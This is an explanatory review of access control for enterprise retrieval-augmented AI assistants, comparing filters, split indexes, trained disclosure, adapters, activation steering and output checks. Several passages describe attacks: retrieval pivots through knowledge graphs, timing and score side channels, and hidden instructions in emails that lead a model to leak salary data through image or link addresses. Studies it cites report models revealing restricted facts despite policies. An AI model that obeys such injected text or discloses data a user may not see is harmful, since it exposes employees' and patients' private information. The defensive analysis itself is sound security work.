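*Metadata-aware RAG for Enforcing Access Control and Metadata-based Filtering* (Chen and Taipalus, 2026) reports a test of a pre-filter, a follow-up to the prototype with 40 fictional patients. The test used 16,412 medical question-and-answer pairs, each labelled with one of 16 types, such as symptoms or treatment. A database recorded which types each of four roles (patient, doctor, researcher and administrator) could read. When a user asked a question, GPT-3.5 worked out which types it concerned, and the software removed any that the user's role did not permit. The vector database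 then searched only the remaining types. Using a model here is reasonable because its guess can only narrow the search within what the role permits.

On 500 randomly chosen pairs, the filter raised context precision (roughly, how much of the retrieved text was relevant) from 0.892 with unfiltered search to 0.953, and answer correctness from 0.490 to 0.562. This suggests that a permission filter need not make answers worse, but it doesn't show that access control itself improves them. Most of the gain probably came from matching the type of question, since a search confined to symptoms returns less irrelevant text.

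There is much less evidence on access control itself. Chen and Taipalus give a few examples in which the filtered system refused and the unfiltered one did not, but they report no error rate over a large set of forbidden requests. Their policy also lists symptoms among the types of data open to doctors but not patients, yet in one example a patient asks about the symptoms of leukaemia and gets an answer marked as allowed. The filter may have worked as configured, with the mistake in the configuration or the write-up.

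### The cost in speed and memory

Permission filters are harder to build into vector search than into an ordinary database. Yalamarthi and Pappachan point out that current vector databases do not fully support fine-grained access control, and that designers have to trade off correct enforcement, speed and recall (the share of the nearest permitted chunks that the search finds) against one another.

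The difficulty arises because most of these databases use an approximate search method, since comparing a question with every chunk would be slow. One such method, HNSW (hierarchical navigable small world), links each embedding to some of its near neighbours. A search starts at one embedding and follows links towards the question, keeping a shortlist of the best candidates. The shortlist is typically five to ten times as long as the number of results wanted, but forbidden chunks can still crowd permitted ones out of it. If the search skips forbidden chunks, it may lose the links that lead to permitted ones. ACORN, a modified form of HNSW, gives each embedding more links so that a path remains after filtering.

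Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra (2026), in *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing*, model the time for one search as

time = a · log N + b · s + c,

where N is the number of chunks in the index, s is the length of the shortlist, and a, b and c are constants that they measure on the machine. If the user may read only some of the chunks, the shortlist has to grow by a factor λ, which is N divided by the number of permitted chunks, rounded up. For the analyst, 1/0.15 ≈ 6.7, so λ is 7, and a search for ten results that needed a shortlist of 100 now needs 700. This explains why separate indexes are so fast. Index size enters only through a logarithm, so making the index smaller saves little in itself. Most of the saving comes from the shorter shortlist, which no longer needs room for forbidden chunks.

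Separate indexes use a lot of memory, though, because a chunk that ten groups may read needs ten copies. In *HONEYBEE*, Zhong, Lentz and colleagues (2025) measured this on simulated organisations with 1,000 users and 100 roles. In one where each user had up to three roles, an index per role took seven times the memory of a single shared index, and an index for every combination of roles took 134 times as much. When users could have up to nine roles, an index for every combination took 408 times as much.

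HoneyBee, a system by Zhong and colleagues, balances search speed against memory use. It starts with one index for everyone and repeatedly splits the largest, moving out the roles that gain the most speed per unit of extra memory. It stops when it reaches the administrator's memory limit. Each role's documents stay together in one index, so documents that roles on both sides of a split may read are copied into both. A lookup table records which indexes each user needs. When a user asks a question, HoneyBee searches those indexes, removes results the user may not read and merges the rest.

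Researchers compared HoneyBee with row-level security, a PostgreSQL feature that here filtered results after a search of one shared index. They tuned both to find 95% of the truly nearest results that the user was permitted to see.

| Simulated organisation | Average share a user may read | HoneyBee's memory, relative to one shared index | Speed, relative to the post-filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy, one role per user | 3.6% | 1.4 times | 6 times as fast |
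| Layered roles, up to three per user | 12.8% | About 3 times | About twice as fast |
| Layered roles, up to nine per user | 28.5% | About 3 times | Little gain available |
| Permissions assigned at random | 5.4% | 1.9 times | 1.3 times as fast |

In Zhong and colleagues' best result, search was 13.5 times as fast and used 1.24 times the memory, with 100 results requested per query. The table gives a fairer idea of what to expect. HoneyBee does well when permissions follow an organisation chart, because the documents divide naturally into groups, but random permissions leave no good places to split them. A firm whose staff share files ad hoc may be closer to the random case. Where users may read more than a quarter of all documents, a plain post-filter is already about as fast as an index per role. HoneyBee's model of recall also leaves out the link between a question's subject and the user's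 permissions, so its recommended settings may be too optimistic for questions like the analyst's.

When somebody joins or leaves a role, HoneyBee updates the lookup table without changing the indexes. Restricting a document takes more work, because the software has to remove it from every index where it no longer belongs.

Han and colleagues divide the data more finely, grouping chunks by the exact set of roles that may read them. They then copy or merge these groups within a storage limit. Copying can keep each index free of forbidden chunks but uses more storage than merging, which mixes them in. A search begins with the indexes that hold only permitted chunks. It then tries the mixed ones with a normal shortlist, and lengthens the shortlist only if a mixed index could still improve on the results so far. Their main version ran 8.7 to 42.6 times as fast as HoneyBee on three datasets, in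 tests where each query came from a single role. They too found that one shared index with a post-filter was more efficient for users who may read most of the data.

HoneyBee's indexes and the merged indexes in Han and colleagues' design contain chunks that some of their users are not allowed to read. Splitting the data makes the search faster, but a filter still has to enforce the boundary. Only an index with no forbidden chunks gives the stronger protection that a firm might expect from the phrase "separate indexes".

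### Outdated permissions and deleted files

None of these designs can correct oversharing. Copied permissions also go out of date, as when someone leaves HR, and an index can keep text after the original is deleted. The software engineering blog tianpan.co (2026) gives several examples. A developer marks a database row as deleted, but its embedding stays in the index. A customer leaves a software service, but its embeddings remain in an index shared with other customers. In the worst example, staff respond to a legal request to erase someone's data by deleting the row from the production database, and they confirm the erasure while the search index still holds the text.

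The fix is to include index entries in the deletion procedure, so that nobody can report a file as deleted until its chunks are gone too. Live checks also help if the software treats a missing file as forbidden. They prevent disclosure through the assistant but do not erase anything, so they would not satisfy a deletion request.

### Links that cross the boundary

After the vector search, some systems gather related material by following links in a knowledge graph, a network that connects documents to the people, companies and systems they mention. Even a correct access check on the vector search does not cover material retrieved through the graph.

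*Retrieval Pivot Attacks in Hybrid RAG* (Thornton, 2026) shows how this goes wrong. An engineer asks about a piece of infrastructure, and the vector search returns only documents the engineer may read. One of them mentions a supplier. The software finds the supplier in the graph, follows its links to someone else's confidential report that also mentions it, and adds the report to the model's input. In the same way, an employee's name could connect an open project plan to a row of the example firm's salary file.

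Thornton built a test collection of 1,000 documents belonging to four organisations and ran 500 queries. Vector search with a pre-filter retrieved nothing forbidden. With graph links added, about 95% of queries retrieved at least one forbidden item, with no attacker involved. The rate was 70% on 50,000 emails from Enron, the collapsed energy company, and 9% on company filings to the US financial regulator, which shared fewer names. These figures measure how often forbidden items reached the model's input, and the model would not necessarily have repeated them all.

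All the leaks took two steps, from a shared name to a forbidden document. When Thornton repeated the permission check at every step, the measured leakage fell to zero on all three collections, with very little delay. It stayed at zero even when up to 5% of the labels were wrong at random. An attacker who could choose the labels would still bypass the check, so the ingestion program has to assign them and ignore any labels the uploader supplies.

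A count of zero leaks may slightly overstate the protection, because Thornton treats names shared by several organisations as neutral and does not count them. The software also passes the model up to three relationships for each name, and any of these could have come from a restricted document. Liu, Zhang and Wang found in *Exposing Privacy Risks in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that graph-based systems may leak less raw text than ordinary retrieval but are much more vulnerable to attacks that extract names and relationships. The firm would therefore need to record the source of each relationship and check that source as well.

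### Timing, scores and shared caches

A post-filter removes forbidden results after the search has processed them, and the processing may leave traces. Security researchers call this a side channel, which means that information escapes through a by-product of a computation, such as the time it takes.

The best evidence comes from ordinary databases and keyword search. Rasin (2024) describes how an attacker can measure the delay when a database discards rows that match a query but that the user may not see. The attack was most reliable when the permission check was slow. Dar, Hershcovitch and Morrison (2023) demonstrated timing leaks through row-level security in PostgreSQL and SQL Server. Search scores can also leak information, because many keyword engines give rare words more weight and count how rare they are across the whole index. The score of a document the analyst may read can therefore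 depend on documents the analyst may not read. Wang, Grubbs and colleagues, in *Side-Channel Attacks on Shared Search Indexes*, found exploitable side channels in search services that several customers share and that filter results after searching.

Each such leak reveals little more than whether some hidden record matches a query, but *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control* (2026) shows that an attacker with a flexible query language can combine many of them. It reports recovering full records from PostgreSQL, and words and sometimes approximate text from the search engines Elasticsearch and OpenSearch.

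An analyst who questions an assistant is in a weaker position than these attackers, because the assistant normally shows no scores and variation in the model's response time would probably hide small differences in search time. The risk is greater if staff can query the search service directly, or if the assistant writes database queries for them. Hiding scores and limiting the number of queries would help. An index that holds only permitted chunks, with its own word counts, removes the cause, which is a security reason to use the extra memory.

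Shared caches create a similar problem at a later stage. Software that runs language models often stores its work on text it has processed, so that another request beginning with the same text starts faster. Veracode's *Timing Side-channel Attacks* (2025) records a vulnerability in vLLM, a widely used program for running models, that could let a user infer from an unusually quick response that somebody else recently sent the same text. A cache of finished answers would be worse, because the analyst could receive an answer written for the HR manager without the software running a search. Each permission group needs its own cache, and the software has to clear stored answers when permissions change.

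### Learning that a document exists

In membership inference, an attacker tries to find out whether a particular document is in a collection, without necessarily reading it. Xu and colleagues describe several methods, including asking questions that the system can answer correctly only if the document is present. Of the 64 attack papers in their survey, 16 deal mainly with inferring or extracting private content. Some of those attacks target one known record, while others use repeated queries to recover as much of an unfamiliar collection as possible.

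Access-aware retrieval prevents most extraction of documents the user may not read, because the model's answer can't depend on text that the search never returned. It does not limit extraction from permitted documents.

A refusal can reveal that restricted data exists. When the medical prototype advised a restricted user to ask a colleague about a patient, it also revealed that the patient had a record, which could itself be sensitive in a hospital. At the firm, the analyst would learn from a refusal to discuss "the redundancy plan" that there is one. The safest reply is the same whether a document is forbidden or doesn't exist, for example that the assistant found nothing the user may read. But an honest user, such as a new member of HR whose permissions haven't arrived yet, then gets no hint that there is a file to ask for.

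## The view that the model should decide what each person may be told

Access-aware retrieval either allows or withholds a whole chunk, but some chunks contain facts that should have different audiences. Suppose a paragraph of HR's hiring plan lists the jobs the firm will advertise next month, the salary for each, and two people it expects to dismiss. The analyst could reasonably know about the jobs, but the assistant can't mention them if the file's ACL admits only HR. Opening the file to everyone would also let the assistant reveal the dismissals.

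*Contextual Candour* (Srivastav, Pape et al., 2026) argues that the model should decide what each person may be told. Organisations can't realistically split millions of documents into passages and set permissions on each. Their real rules often concern kinds of information, such as personnel matters, wherever they appear. A model also writes new text that combines several sources, and no file's access control list covers the result. Allowing or blocking whole documents will therefore withhold too much or reveal too much.

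Supporters' best argument against filtering chunks is that a model may need a forbidden fact to give a permitted answer. An intern might be allowed to know that the company was profitable but not that its revenue was $42.5 million. If a filter removes the figures, the model has no basis for telling the intern that the company was profitable. The argument is weaker where somebody has already written a summary for all staff, because the filter can let that through, so it matters most for questions that nobody anticipated.

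### Graduated disclosure

Under graduated disclosure, the detail and sensitivity of an answer depend on what the user is authorised to know, so one question can have several correct answers. Srivastav and colleagues illustrate this with Project Atlas, an invented plan for a mobile app, which they divide into eight layers of increasing sensitivity. An intern may learn the project's name and purpose. A business analyst may also learn that it will cost $6.7 million to develop, and a department manager may see running costs and expected market share. Only an executive may learn of the plan to poach a competitor's engineers. All eight layers are mixed in one continuous text, and the model receives all of it whoever is asking.

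The method doesn't guarantee that the model will follow the policy. It also assumes that other software correctly establishes the user's role and stops anyone from overwriting it. If the role is wrong, the model will apply the wrong policy.

To train the model, Srivastav and colleagues use reinforcement learning. The model writes four answers to each question, software scores them, and training makes the better-scoring answers more likely. A second model acts as judge and estimates how much of each answer falls into each of three bands of sensitivity. One part of the score is

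R = 2.0 × A − 1.2 × U,

where A is the share of the answer that the role may receive and U is the share it may not. This is lenient, since an answer scores above zero as long as more than 37.5% of it is permitted. Other parts of the score push the answers for different roles apart, for example by expecting at least 12 figures in a full answer to an executive.

The training includes a separate penalty for leaks. The judge compares the answer with each forbidden fact and looks for exact, paraphrased or rounded versions. A leak that the judge rates as certain lowers the score by about three points, even if the model only gave a rounded figure. When the researchers removed this penalty, the share of answers with a leak rose from 6.3% to 31.2%.

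Tests of the method used invented company records with four roles and clinical notes with three. An answer is appropriate if it is consistent with the source and reveals no forbidden fact.

| System | Company records: answers with a leak | Company records: appropriate answers | Clinical notes: answers with a leak | Clinical notes: appropriate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-14B, policy in the prompt | 46.5% | 48.5% | 58.1% | 35.7% |
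| Qwen-2.5-14B, fine-tuned on full answers and refusals | 55.7% | 42.9% | 51.0% | 40.6% |
| Mistral Large 3, policy in the prompt | 28.7% | 65.5% | 27.2% | 63.7% |
| GPT-5.1, policy in the prompt | 17.9% | 79.2% | 27.0% | 69.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B, trained for graduated disclosure | 6.3% | 90.3% | 9.7% | 85.9% |

This is a large improvement, and it took only 24 to 30 hours of training on one graphics processor. But the 6.3% average includes executives, who account for a quarter of the questions and may see everything, so nothing can leak to them. For the other three roles the rate is about 8.4%. Other base models did worse, and Llama-3.1-8B still leaked in 38% of its answers about clinical notes after the same training. These rates are for fairly direct questions. Benchmarks such as SUDOBENCH cover the harder case of insistent users.

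A vague answer can also reveal a lot. In one published example, a hospital support worker asks for a patient's test results, which support staff may not see. The trained model withholds the results but explains that some of the tests were meant to check for a brain tumour. A plain refusal would have protected the patient better.

Srivastav and colleagues left out the comparison that would best test their view. They excluded chunk filtering because they considered it a solution to a different problem. But their company records start as eight labelled layers, and a filter could have given the model only the layers that each role may read. They wrote the layers so that nobody could infer the higher ones from the lower ones, which means this filter would have leaked almost nothing. The comparison would have shown how much better the answers get when the model reads everything. Without it, the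 results show that training works better than prompting, but not that the model needs to see the forbidden text.

The policy is also fixed during training, so if the firm creates a role or reclassifies a type of information, it has to revise the targets and retrain the model. The tests used only nested roles, in which each role may see everything the role below it may see. In real firms, finance and HR may each hold files that the other can't read.

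### Putting the policy in the prompt

The simplest method needs no training. A developer writes the access policy into the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before the user's question), and the software adds the user's role. In the example firm, the prompt might state that only HR may learn individual salaries and that this user is an analyst. The retrieved text follows, with the salaries still in it. If the policy changes, the developer edits the prompt, and the new rule applies from the next question on.

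How well this works depends heavily on the model. In the table above, GPT-5.1 leaked less than half as often as the much smaller Qwen model under the same instructions, but it still leaked in more than one answer in six. Newer models may well do better.

Rules that interact make the task harder. *OrgAccess* (Sanyal, Maharana and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark with 40 types of permission, and its hardest questions involve five permissions at once. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (Klisura, Khoury and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o-mini on this benchmark. The model had to decide whether each request deserved full access, partial access or a rejection. Its F1 score, averaged over the three kinds of decision, was 0.29 on the easy questions and 0.20 on the hard ones. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and combines precision (the share of the model's decisions of one kind that were right) with recall (the share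 of the cases of that kind that it found).

On the medium and hard questions, the model never correctly gave anyone full access, so its F1 for full access was zero. A second step that checked the request against fixed rules raised the averages to 0.38 and 0.25, which is still poor. Even if it protected the salary file, an assistant like this would frustrate the HR manager by withholding data the manager is allowed to see.

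### Fine-tuning on labelled refusals

Fine-tuning replaces written instructions with examples. Each example contains a role, a question and the correct response, either an answer or a refusal. For the firm described here, one example would pair the analyst's question about salaries with a refusal, and another would pair the same question from the HR manager with the figures. After enough examples, the model should apply the pattern to new questions.

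In *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations*, Almheiri, Kongrat and colleagues (2025) tested several versions of this approach. In one set of results, their best system made the right decision 97% of the time on synthetic data. It wrongly permitted 3% of requests from people whose role existed but lacked the necessary permission. On questions adapted from an existing dataset, the false-permit rate ranged from 13% to 27%, depending on the system and the organisation's structure.

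The same system that scored 97% made the right decision only 43% of the time when the role label was broken. An ordinary permission check can deny access whenever it doesn't recognise a label, following the principle of fail-safe defaults. A developer who fine-tunes a model for access control should still put such a check in front of it.

Labelled refusals are also a poor way to teach partial answers. Srivastav and colleagues fine-tuned models on full answers and refusals, and in tests these models leaked data in more than half of their responses. The training data contained no partial answers, because nobody can write out every acceptable summary for every role.

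### A separate adapter for each permission group

An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes how a model behaves while its original weights stay fixed. Fine-tuning an adapter takes much less compute than fine-tuning the whole model, so an organisation can practically train several. In *Permissioned LLMs*, Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues (2025) use adapters to keep training data separate. They group documents that require the same permissions into domains, train adapters on particular domains, and have ordinary software choose the adapter that matches the user's permissions.

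Suppose the firm has three domains: general files, HR files and finance files. It trains one adapter on each. When the analyst, who may read only general files, asks a question, the software loads only the general adapter. The model can't repeat anything it learned from the HR files, because the adapter trained on them isn't loaded.

This is a strong guarantee, and it depends on an ordinary program choosing the right adapter, not on the model's judgment. In this respect adapters are more like access-aware retrieval than graduated disclosure. They also share access-aware retrieval's weakness with mixed documents, since each file belongs wholly to one domain. Adapters protect only what the model learned in training. If the retrieval system puts a salary row in the prompt, the choice of adapter won't hide it.

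Difficulties start when a user may read several domains. Jayaraman and colleagues first loaded all the relevant adapters and averaged their effects, but the model's performance collapsed with more than two domains. Merging the adapters' weights in advance worked better, but quality still fell as the number of adapters grew. The best results came from training a new adapter on each combination of domains that some user may read. Ten domains could produce about 1,000 combinations. Most organisations would need far fewer, but they would have to train on the same HR documents for every combination that includes HR.

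The same paper proposes an audit. A tester asks a question about one domain as a user with access to it, then asks it again as a user with access only to other domains, and compares how well the model answers. A wide gap suggests that the separation works, but the model may still leak some data, so an auditor should also check the answers given to the second user.

*AdapterSwap* (Fleshman, Khan and colleagues, 2024) adds a way to choose among a user's permitted adapters. The software compares the question with samples from each adapter's training data and picks the closest match. The researchers trained adapters on pages from 21 websites and had the model complete each page from its first half. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next words at each point, so a low value means the text is familiar. Perplexity was between 1.9 and 4.2 with access to the right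 adapter, depending on the base model, and between 15 and 68 without it.

The software ranked the right adapter first only 69% to 81% of the time. A wrong choice makes the answer worse but doesn't cause a leak, because forbidden adapters are never candidates. Adapters also make deletion easier, because a firm that has to remove a document retrains only the adapter trained on it. The adapters in these experiments had less than 0.1% as many weights as the base model.

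### Working out the authorisation before answering

*Chain-of-Authorization* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to write out its access decision before it answers. The software adds permission labels for the user and each retrieved document to the prompt. The model first lists the permissions that the question and the documents require, then lists those the user holds, and then states whether the two match. For the analyst's question about salaries, it would note that the document requires HR permission, that the user doesn't have it, and that it must refuse.

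The training examples cover users with the right permissions, users with the wrong ones and members of the public with none. The researchers trained three small models, with between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, and tested them on general knowledge, retrieved documents and the use of software tools. When the permissions didn't match, the models refused almost every time.

Authorised users got less accurate answers on some tasks. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, Mistral-7B answered 57% of questions correctly after this training, compared with 67% after ordinary fine-tuning. The smallest model also answered 6.5% of the public's requests about restricted subjects, even though none were designed to trick it.

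Li and colleagues tested whether the written decision controls the response by inserting false statements into the decision. When they made the model write that an authorised user lacked permission, it went from never refusing to always refusing. This is good evidence that the model follows what it has written. It also suggests a risk, because a false statement that the permissions match might release the data just as reliably.

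The model may not need to decide who can see retrieved documents. Li and colleagues define access as allowed if the user holds every label that the task requires. Once the documents have labels, a few lines of ordinary code can check this without error before the text reaches the model. The method is more useful when the answer comes from the model's training, because there is no labeled document to check and something has to work out which permission the question requires.

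### Steering the model's internal activations

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces activations, long lists of numbers that represent what it has read so far. Researchers can change a model's behaviour by adjusting these numbers while it runs. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same question produces distinguishable activations under different permissions. Its method, AAAC, uses these differences to control access without further training.

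A developer first runs sample questions for each department through the model and averages the activations. The average for HR becomes HR's anchor, and so on for the other departments. When a user asks a question, the software measures how far the activations are from the anchor for that user's department. If they are close, the model answers normally. If they are very far away, the software refuses. In between, it changes the activations h to

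h + 0.6 (c − h) − 0.02 Σ (cⱼ − h),

where c is the anchor for the user's department and each cⱼ is the anchor for a department whose data the user may not see. The activations move 60% of the way towards the permitted anchor and very slightly away from each forbidden one.

On synthetic questions about five departments, the violation rate was 0.5% to 0.9% with AAAC, compared with 1.8% to 3.3% when the policy was put in the prompt. These figures understate violations for both methods, because the measure counts restricted terms in the answer and could miss a paraphrase. With AAAC, answers took 10% to 25% longer than with a plain prompt.

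It isn't clear that the steering itself reduces violations. When Zhang and colleagues varied the pull towards the permitted anchor, the violation rate was 1.3% both at their chosen strength and with no pull. Removing the push away from forbidden anchors made no difference either. Some of the benefit may come from the refusals. The researchers also expect trouble where departments legitimately share information or a question spans several departments, which is common in a real firm.

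Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train the adjustment instead in *PERMIT*. They found that changing a user's permissions shifts the model's activations mostly along a few directions. In one model, 13 of 3,584 directions accounted for 80% of the variation. PERMIT learns a small correction along such directions for each permission level and leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

The researchers tested PERMIT on a medical dataset with four roles and four permission levels for each. With the policy in the prompt, Llama-3.1-8B revealed restricted information in 9.0% of cases and Qwen2.5-7B in 42.2%. PERMIT reduced these rates to 0.0% and 2.5%. Llama's answers to permitted questions stayed about as accurate as before, and Qwen's improved considerably.

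The permission levels in this test specify which fields of a record a user may see. If a record has separate fields, software can remove the forbidden ones before the model reads it, so PERMIT would be more useful for notes without clear fields. Sun and colleagues claim no formal guarantee for PERMIT and recommend adding it to existing access controls.

### Testing models on exact database rules

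Klisura and colleagues compared three of these approaches on the same task, in which a model turns a plain English question about a database into a query in SQL, the standard database language. They took the databases and questions from two collections, Spider and BIRD, and created four roles for each database. The first role could read everything, the second only some tables, the third all tables but only some columns, and the fourth very little. This gave about 19,600 test cases from Spider and 35,800 from BIRD. Ordinary software determined the correct decision for each case.

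In the one-step method, a model received the question, the role and the policy, and either wrote a query or refused. In the two-step method, one model wrote the query without seeing the policy, and a second model, the verifier, checked the query against the policy. Neither method's prompts contained worked examples. The third method fine-tuned a model on Spider examples, each paired with the correct query or refusal. The table gives F1 for refusals.

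| Model | Spider: one step | Spider: with verifier | Spider: fine-tuned | BIRD: one step | BIRD: with verifier | BIRD: fine-tuned on Spider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | .797 | .877 | – | .701 | .852 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 (14B version) | .832 | .883 | – | .757 | .851 | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | .713 | .871 | .878 | .633 | .839 | .646 |
| Mistral 7B | .599 | .874 | .933 | .552 | .816 | .663 |

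The verifier helped every model, and the weakest gained most. With a verifier, the models' Spider scores were nearly identical, probably because GPT-4o-mini did the checking in each case. When Llama or Mistral checked GPT-4o-mini's queries instead, F1 fell to about .67, so the benefit of a second step depends on how good the checking model is. It also depends on the prompt. When the prompt included worked examples, adding the verifier lowered GPT-4o-mini's score from .832 to .775.

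Separating the two jobs also improved the queries. Among the Spider requests that GPT-4o-mini correctly permitted, the share of queries that returned the right result rose from 42% to 68%, presumably because the model no longer had to handle permissions while writing the SQL.

Fine-tuned Mistral had the best score on Spider, at .933, but fell to .663 on BIRD, whose databases it had not been trained on. BIRD also has longer policies and more complicated databases, so unfamiliarity may not explain the whole drop. The Spider test may also have been fairly easy for a fine-tuned model, because its questions and pairings of database and role were new, but its databases may not have been. A firm that fine-tunes a model on its current systems should retest the model whenever it adds a system.

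Longer policies made every method less reliable. The researchers divided BIRD's policies into three groups, which averaged about 2,700, 8,000 and 22,700 characters.

| Method | Short policies: F1 and false permits | Medium policies: F1 and false permits | Long policies: F1 and false permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, one step with worked examples | .81, 12.8% | .71, 22.8% | .63, 19.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini with a verifier | .90, 5.5% | .79, 17.3% | .69, 33.0% |
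| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned | .77, 8.0% | .66, 20.0% | .55, 40.0% |

The verifier was the safest method on short policies, but on long ones it wrongly permitted a third of forbidden requests. Klisura and colleagues also report a recall of .974 for the verifier on long policies, but a verifier that caught 97.4% of forbidden requests could not have permitted 33% of them. For GPT-4o-mini, the figures are consistent if precision and recall in this part of the paper describe permits rather than refusals, and in that case the false-permit rates stand.

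Smaller models sometimes began with a refusal and then wrote the forbidden query, an error that software could easily catch by discarding anything after a refusal. Other errors were harder to spot, such as permitting a query because the table was allowed when one of its columns was not.

All four models are old and small by the standards of late 2026, and current models would probably score much higher. The results are more useful for showing patterns than for estimating what an assistant would do today.

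### Rules for tables and rules for text

One objection to this experiment is that the database could have enforced every rule exactly. BIRD's policies consist of GRANT statements, which tell a database which tables and columns a role may read. PostgreSQL, the database system in the test, applies a long list of them as reliably as a short one. If the firm keeps salaries in a database, it should run the analyst's queries under the analyst's own role. The model can then write any query, and the database will reject the ones that read salaries.

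It still helps if the model knows the rules. *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control* (2026) points out that a model may reject a question that permitted data could answer. If the analyst may read pay bands but not salaries and asks about engineers' pay, a model that knows these permissions can query the pay bands. A database that only enforces permissions would reject a query on the salary table without offering an alternative. With the database enforcing permissions, a mistake by the model would deny the analyst a useful answer but would not reveal a salary.

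Supporters of this view can reply that free text has no columns, so a GRANT statement cannot separate the jobs from the dismissals in HR's hiring plan. Klisura and colleagues chose databases because software can check the decisions exactly, and they caution that their findings may not carry over to summaries and reports, where violations are subtler. But there is little reason to expect models to avoid subtle violations more easily.

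Someone also has to define the rules for text. To train their model, Srivastav and colleagues needed a list of forbidden facts for each record and role. A firm that can produce such lists could also use them to split its most sensitive documents and have a filter enforce the split. But the model needs the lists only for a training sample and can then be applied to unlabelled documents.

The firm could therefore keep the ordinary permission check for most files and let the model judge only those that mix open and restricted passages. The salary file would never reach the analyst's session, but the hiring plan could. This requires a new kind of permission, which lets the assistant read a file on the analyst's behalf even though the analyst may not open it. Whoever grants this permission should expect some of the restricted passages to leak, and should not grant it for any file where a leak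 would be unacceptable.

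## The view that every answer should be checked before release

If the firm lets its assistant read HR's hiring plan on the analyst's behalf, the model will sometimes mention the dismissals. A filter that checks each answer before the analyst reads it could catch some of these disclosures. It could also make up for earlier mistakes in file permissions. If somebody has accidentally shared the salary file with all staff, access-aware retrieval will return it to the analyst, but the filter could still block an answer that reveals the salaries.

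Earlier checks rely on correct permissions and a model that follows its instructions. An output filter can use its own definition of sensitive data, so it may still work when both have failed. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), a design for protecting AI agents, makes the output filter the final enforcement point because it can stop a forbidden reply even after an attack has influenced the agent. *ARBITER* (2025) adds AI filters to role-based access control, partly because documents can be wrongly classified and models can fail to follow instructions, but it reports that performance isn't yet good enough for deployment.

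### What each kind of filter can detect

Under NIST's control on output filtering, SI-15, the organisation defines what it expects a program to produce. The simplest definition is a pattern, which a filter uses to find text with a fixed shape, such as a card number. Pattern filters are fast and consistent. *Multi-Stage Prompt Inference Attacks on Enterprise LLM Systems* (2025) adds a lookup that checks any nine-digit number in an answer against a database of known secret codes. This avoids false alarms over order numbers, but someone has to list the secrets first. Patterns are little use for salaries, because "£48,000" could also be a budget or the price of a van.

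Entity recognition uses a small model to label the people, organisations and sums of money in a text. The filter could then flag any answer that mentions both an employee and an amount, but it would miss "the newest engineer earns slightly more than the others", which names nobody and gives no figure. *Secure Multifaceted-RAG for Enterprise* (2025) deals with a similar problem in a filter meant to keep car engineers' confidential questions from reaching an outside model. That filter caught only 74% of the confidential questions that left out project names, according to the survey *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026).

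Fingerprinting compares answers with the protected files. The software computes a short code from every run of, say, eight words in each file and does the same for the answer. A shared code means the answer has copied a passage. This works well for HR's written policies, but a paraphrase produces different codes, and a single salary is too short to fingerprint.

To catch paraphrases, the filter has to compare meanings. *Judging Before Propagation* (2026) describes a way to do this for messages between AI agents. The software splits a message into sentence-like claims and turns each protected fact into a short statement. It immediately flags any claim that contains the protected value. It then converts the remaining claims and the statements into embeddings and discards pairs whose similarity is below 0.35. A second model tests the remaining pairs in both directions for entailment, which means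 that one sentence follows from the other. The earlier steps avoid most of the slower entailment testing, but a paraphrase that scores below 0.35 never reaches that test.

A classifier trained on labelled examples doesn't need a list of secrets, but it still needs information about who will read the answer. Persona Guardrail's developers compared four designs, including a fine-tuned classifier and a search for similar examples. They chose a general language model instructed to classify each reply, because it was simple to deploy and reasonably fast, and it worked across many kinds of agent.

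A firm can use a second language model to judge each answer, giving it the question, the user's role, the policy and the retrieved documents. The extra context should help it recognise a disguised leak, but it can also mislead the judge. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested five guard models on the same answers with and without five harmless Wikipedia passages added to the question. The verdict changed in 8.4% of cases on average, and a manual check of 150 changes found that 64% were for the worse. Most of the effect appeared with a single passage, and asking the guard models to reason harder helped only slightly. The test was about harmful content, but a judge of access rights would need even more context.

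If the judge reads text from an outsider's email, a hidden instruction can reach the judge as well as the assistant. *PerceptFence* (2026), a design for assistants that can view a user's screen, keeps raw screen text out of its output guard. The guard uses fixed lists to look for forbidden fragments and for phrases that reveal the existence or format of protected content. This protects the guard from manipulation but makes it crude. When tested without the system's other controls, it blocked all output in the sensitive cases.

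The firm can also check permissions a second time. The software records the source of every chunk in the model's input and, just before release, confirms that the user may read each source. This would catch an outdated copy of an ACL, or a cached answer about to go to the wrong person. The check should cover every chunk, because a model can use a salary row without citing it. The check is deterministic, and wording doesn't affect its result. Like the first permission check, though, it can't correct oversharing. It would also keep the analyst from receiving any answer based on the hiring plan, unless the firm exempts that file and relies on another filter.

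### Links, images and network calls

An answer can send data out of the firm before anyone reads it. Many chat programs display an image by fetching it from the web address in the answer, and whoever runs the server at that address receives the request. If a hidden instruction leads the model to put salary data in the address, the data leaves as soon as the answer appears on the HR manager's screen. Users usually have to click a link to open it, but some chat programs fetch linked pages automatically to show a preview. Tools that browse the web or run code can make requests directly.

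The firm can close most of these channels by checking where requests go. The chat window can refuse images from outside the firm. For links, the model can cite a source by number and the software can insert the stored address, so the model never writes an address. Tools can run without internet access, or go through a proxy, a server that forwards requests only to approved sites. Encoding the salaries doesn't help an attacker get past these rules, because the rules depend only on a request's destination.

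Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, prove that software can exactly enforce a rule against specified actions if it observes every action and can stop each one before it happens. Real systems often do not meet these conditions. A developer may forget about link previews, or an approved site may accept uploads from anyone. Even the choice of which approved page to open can reveal a little information to someone who monitors those pages.

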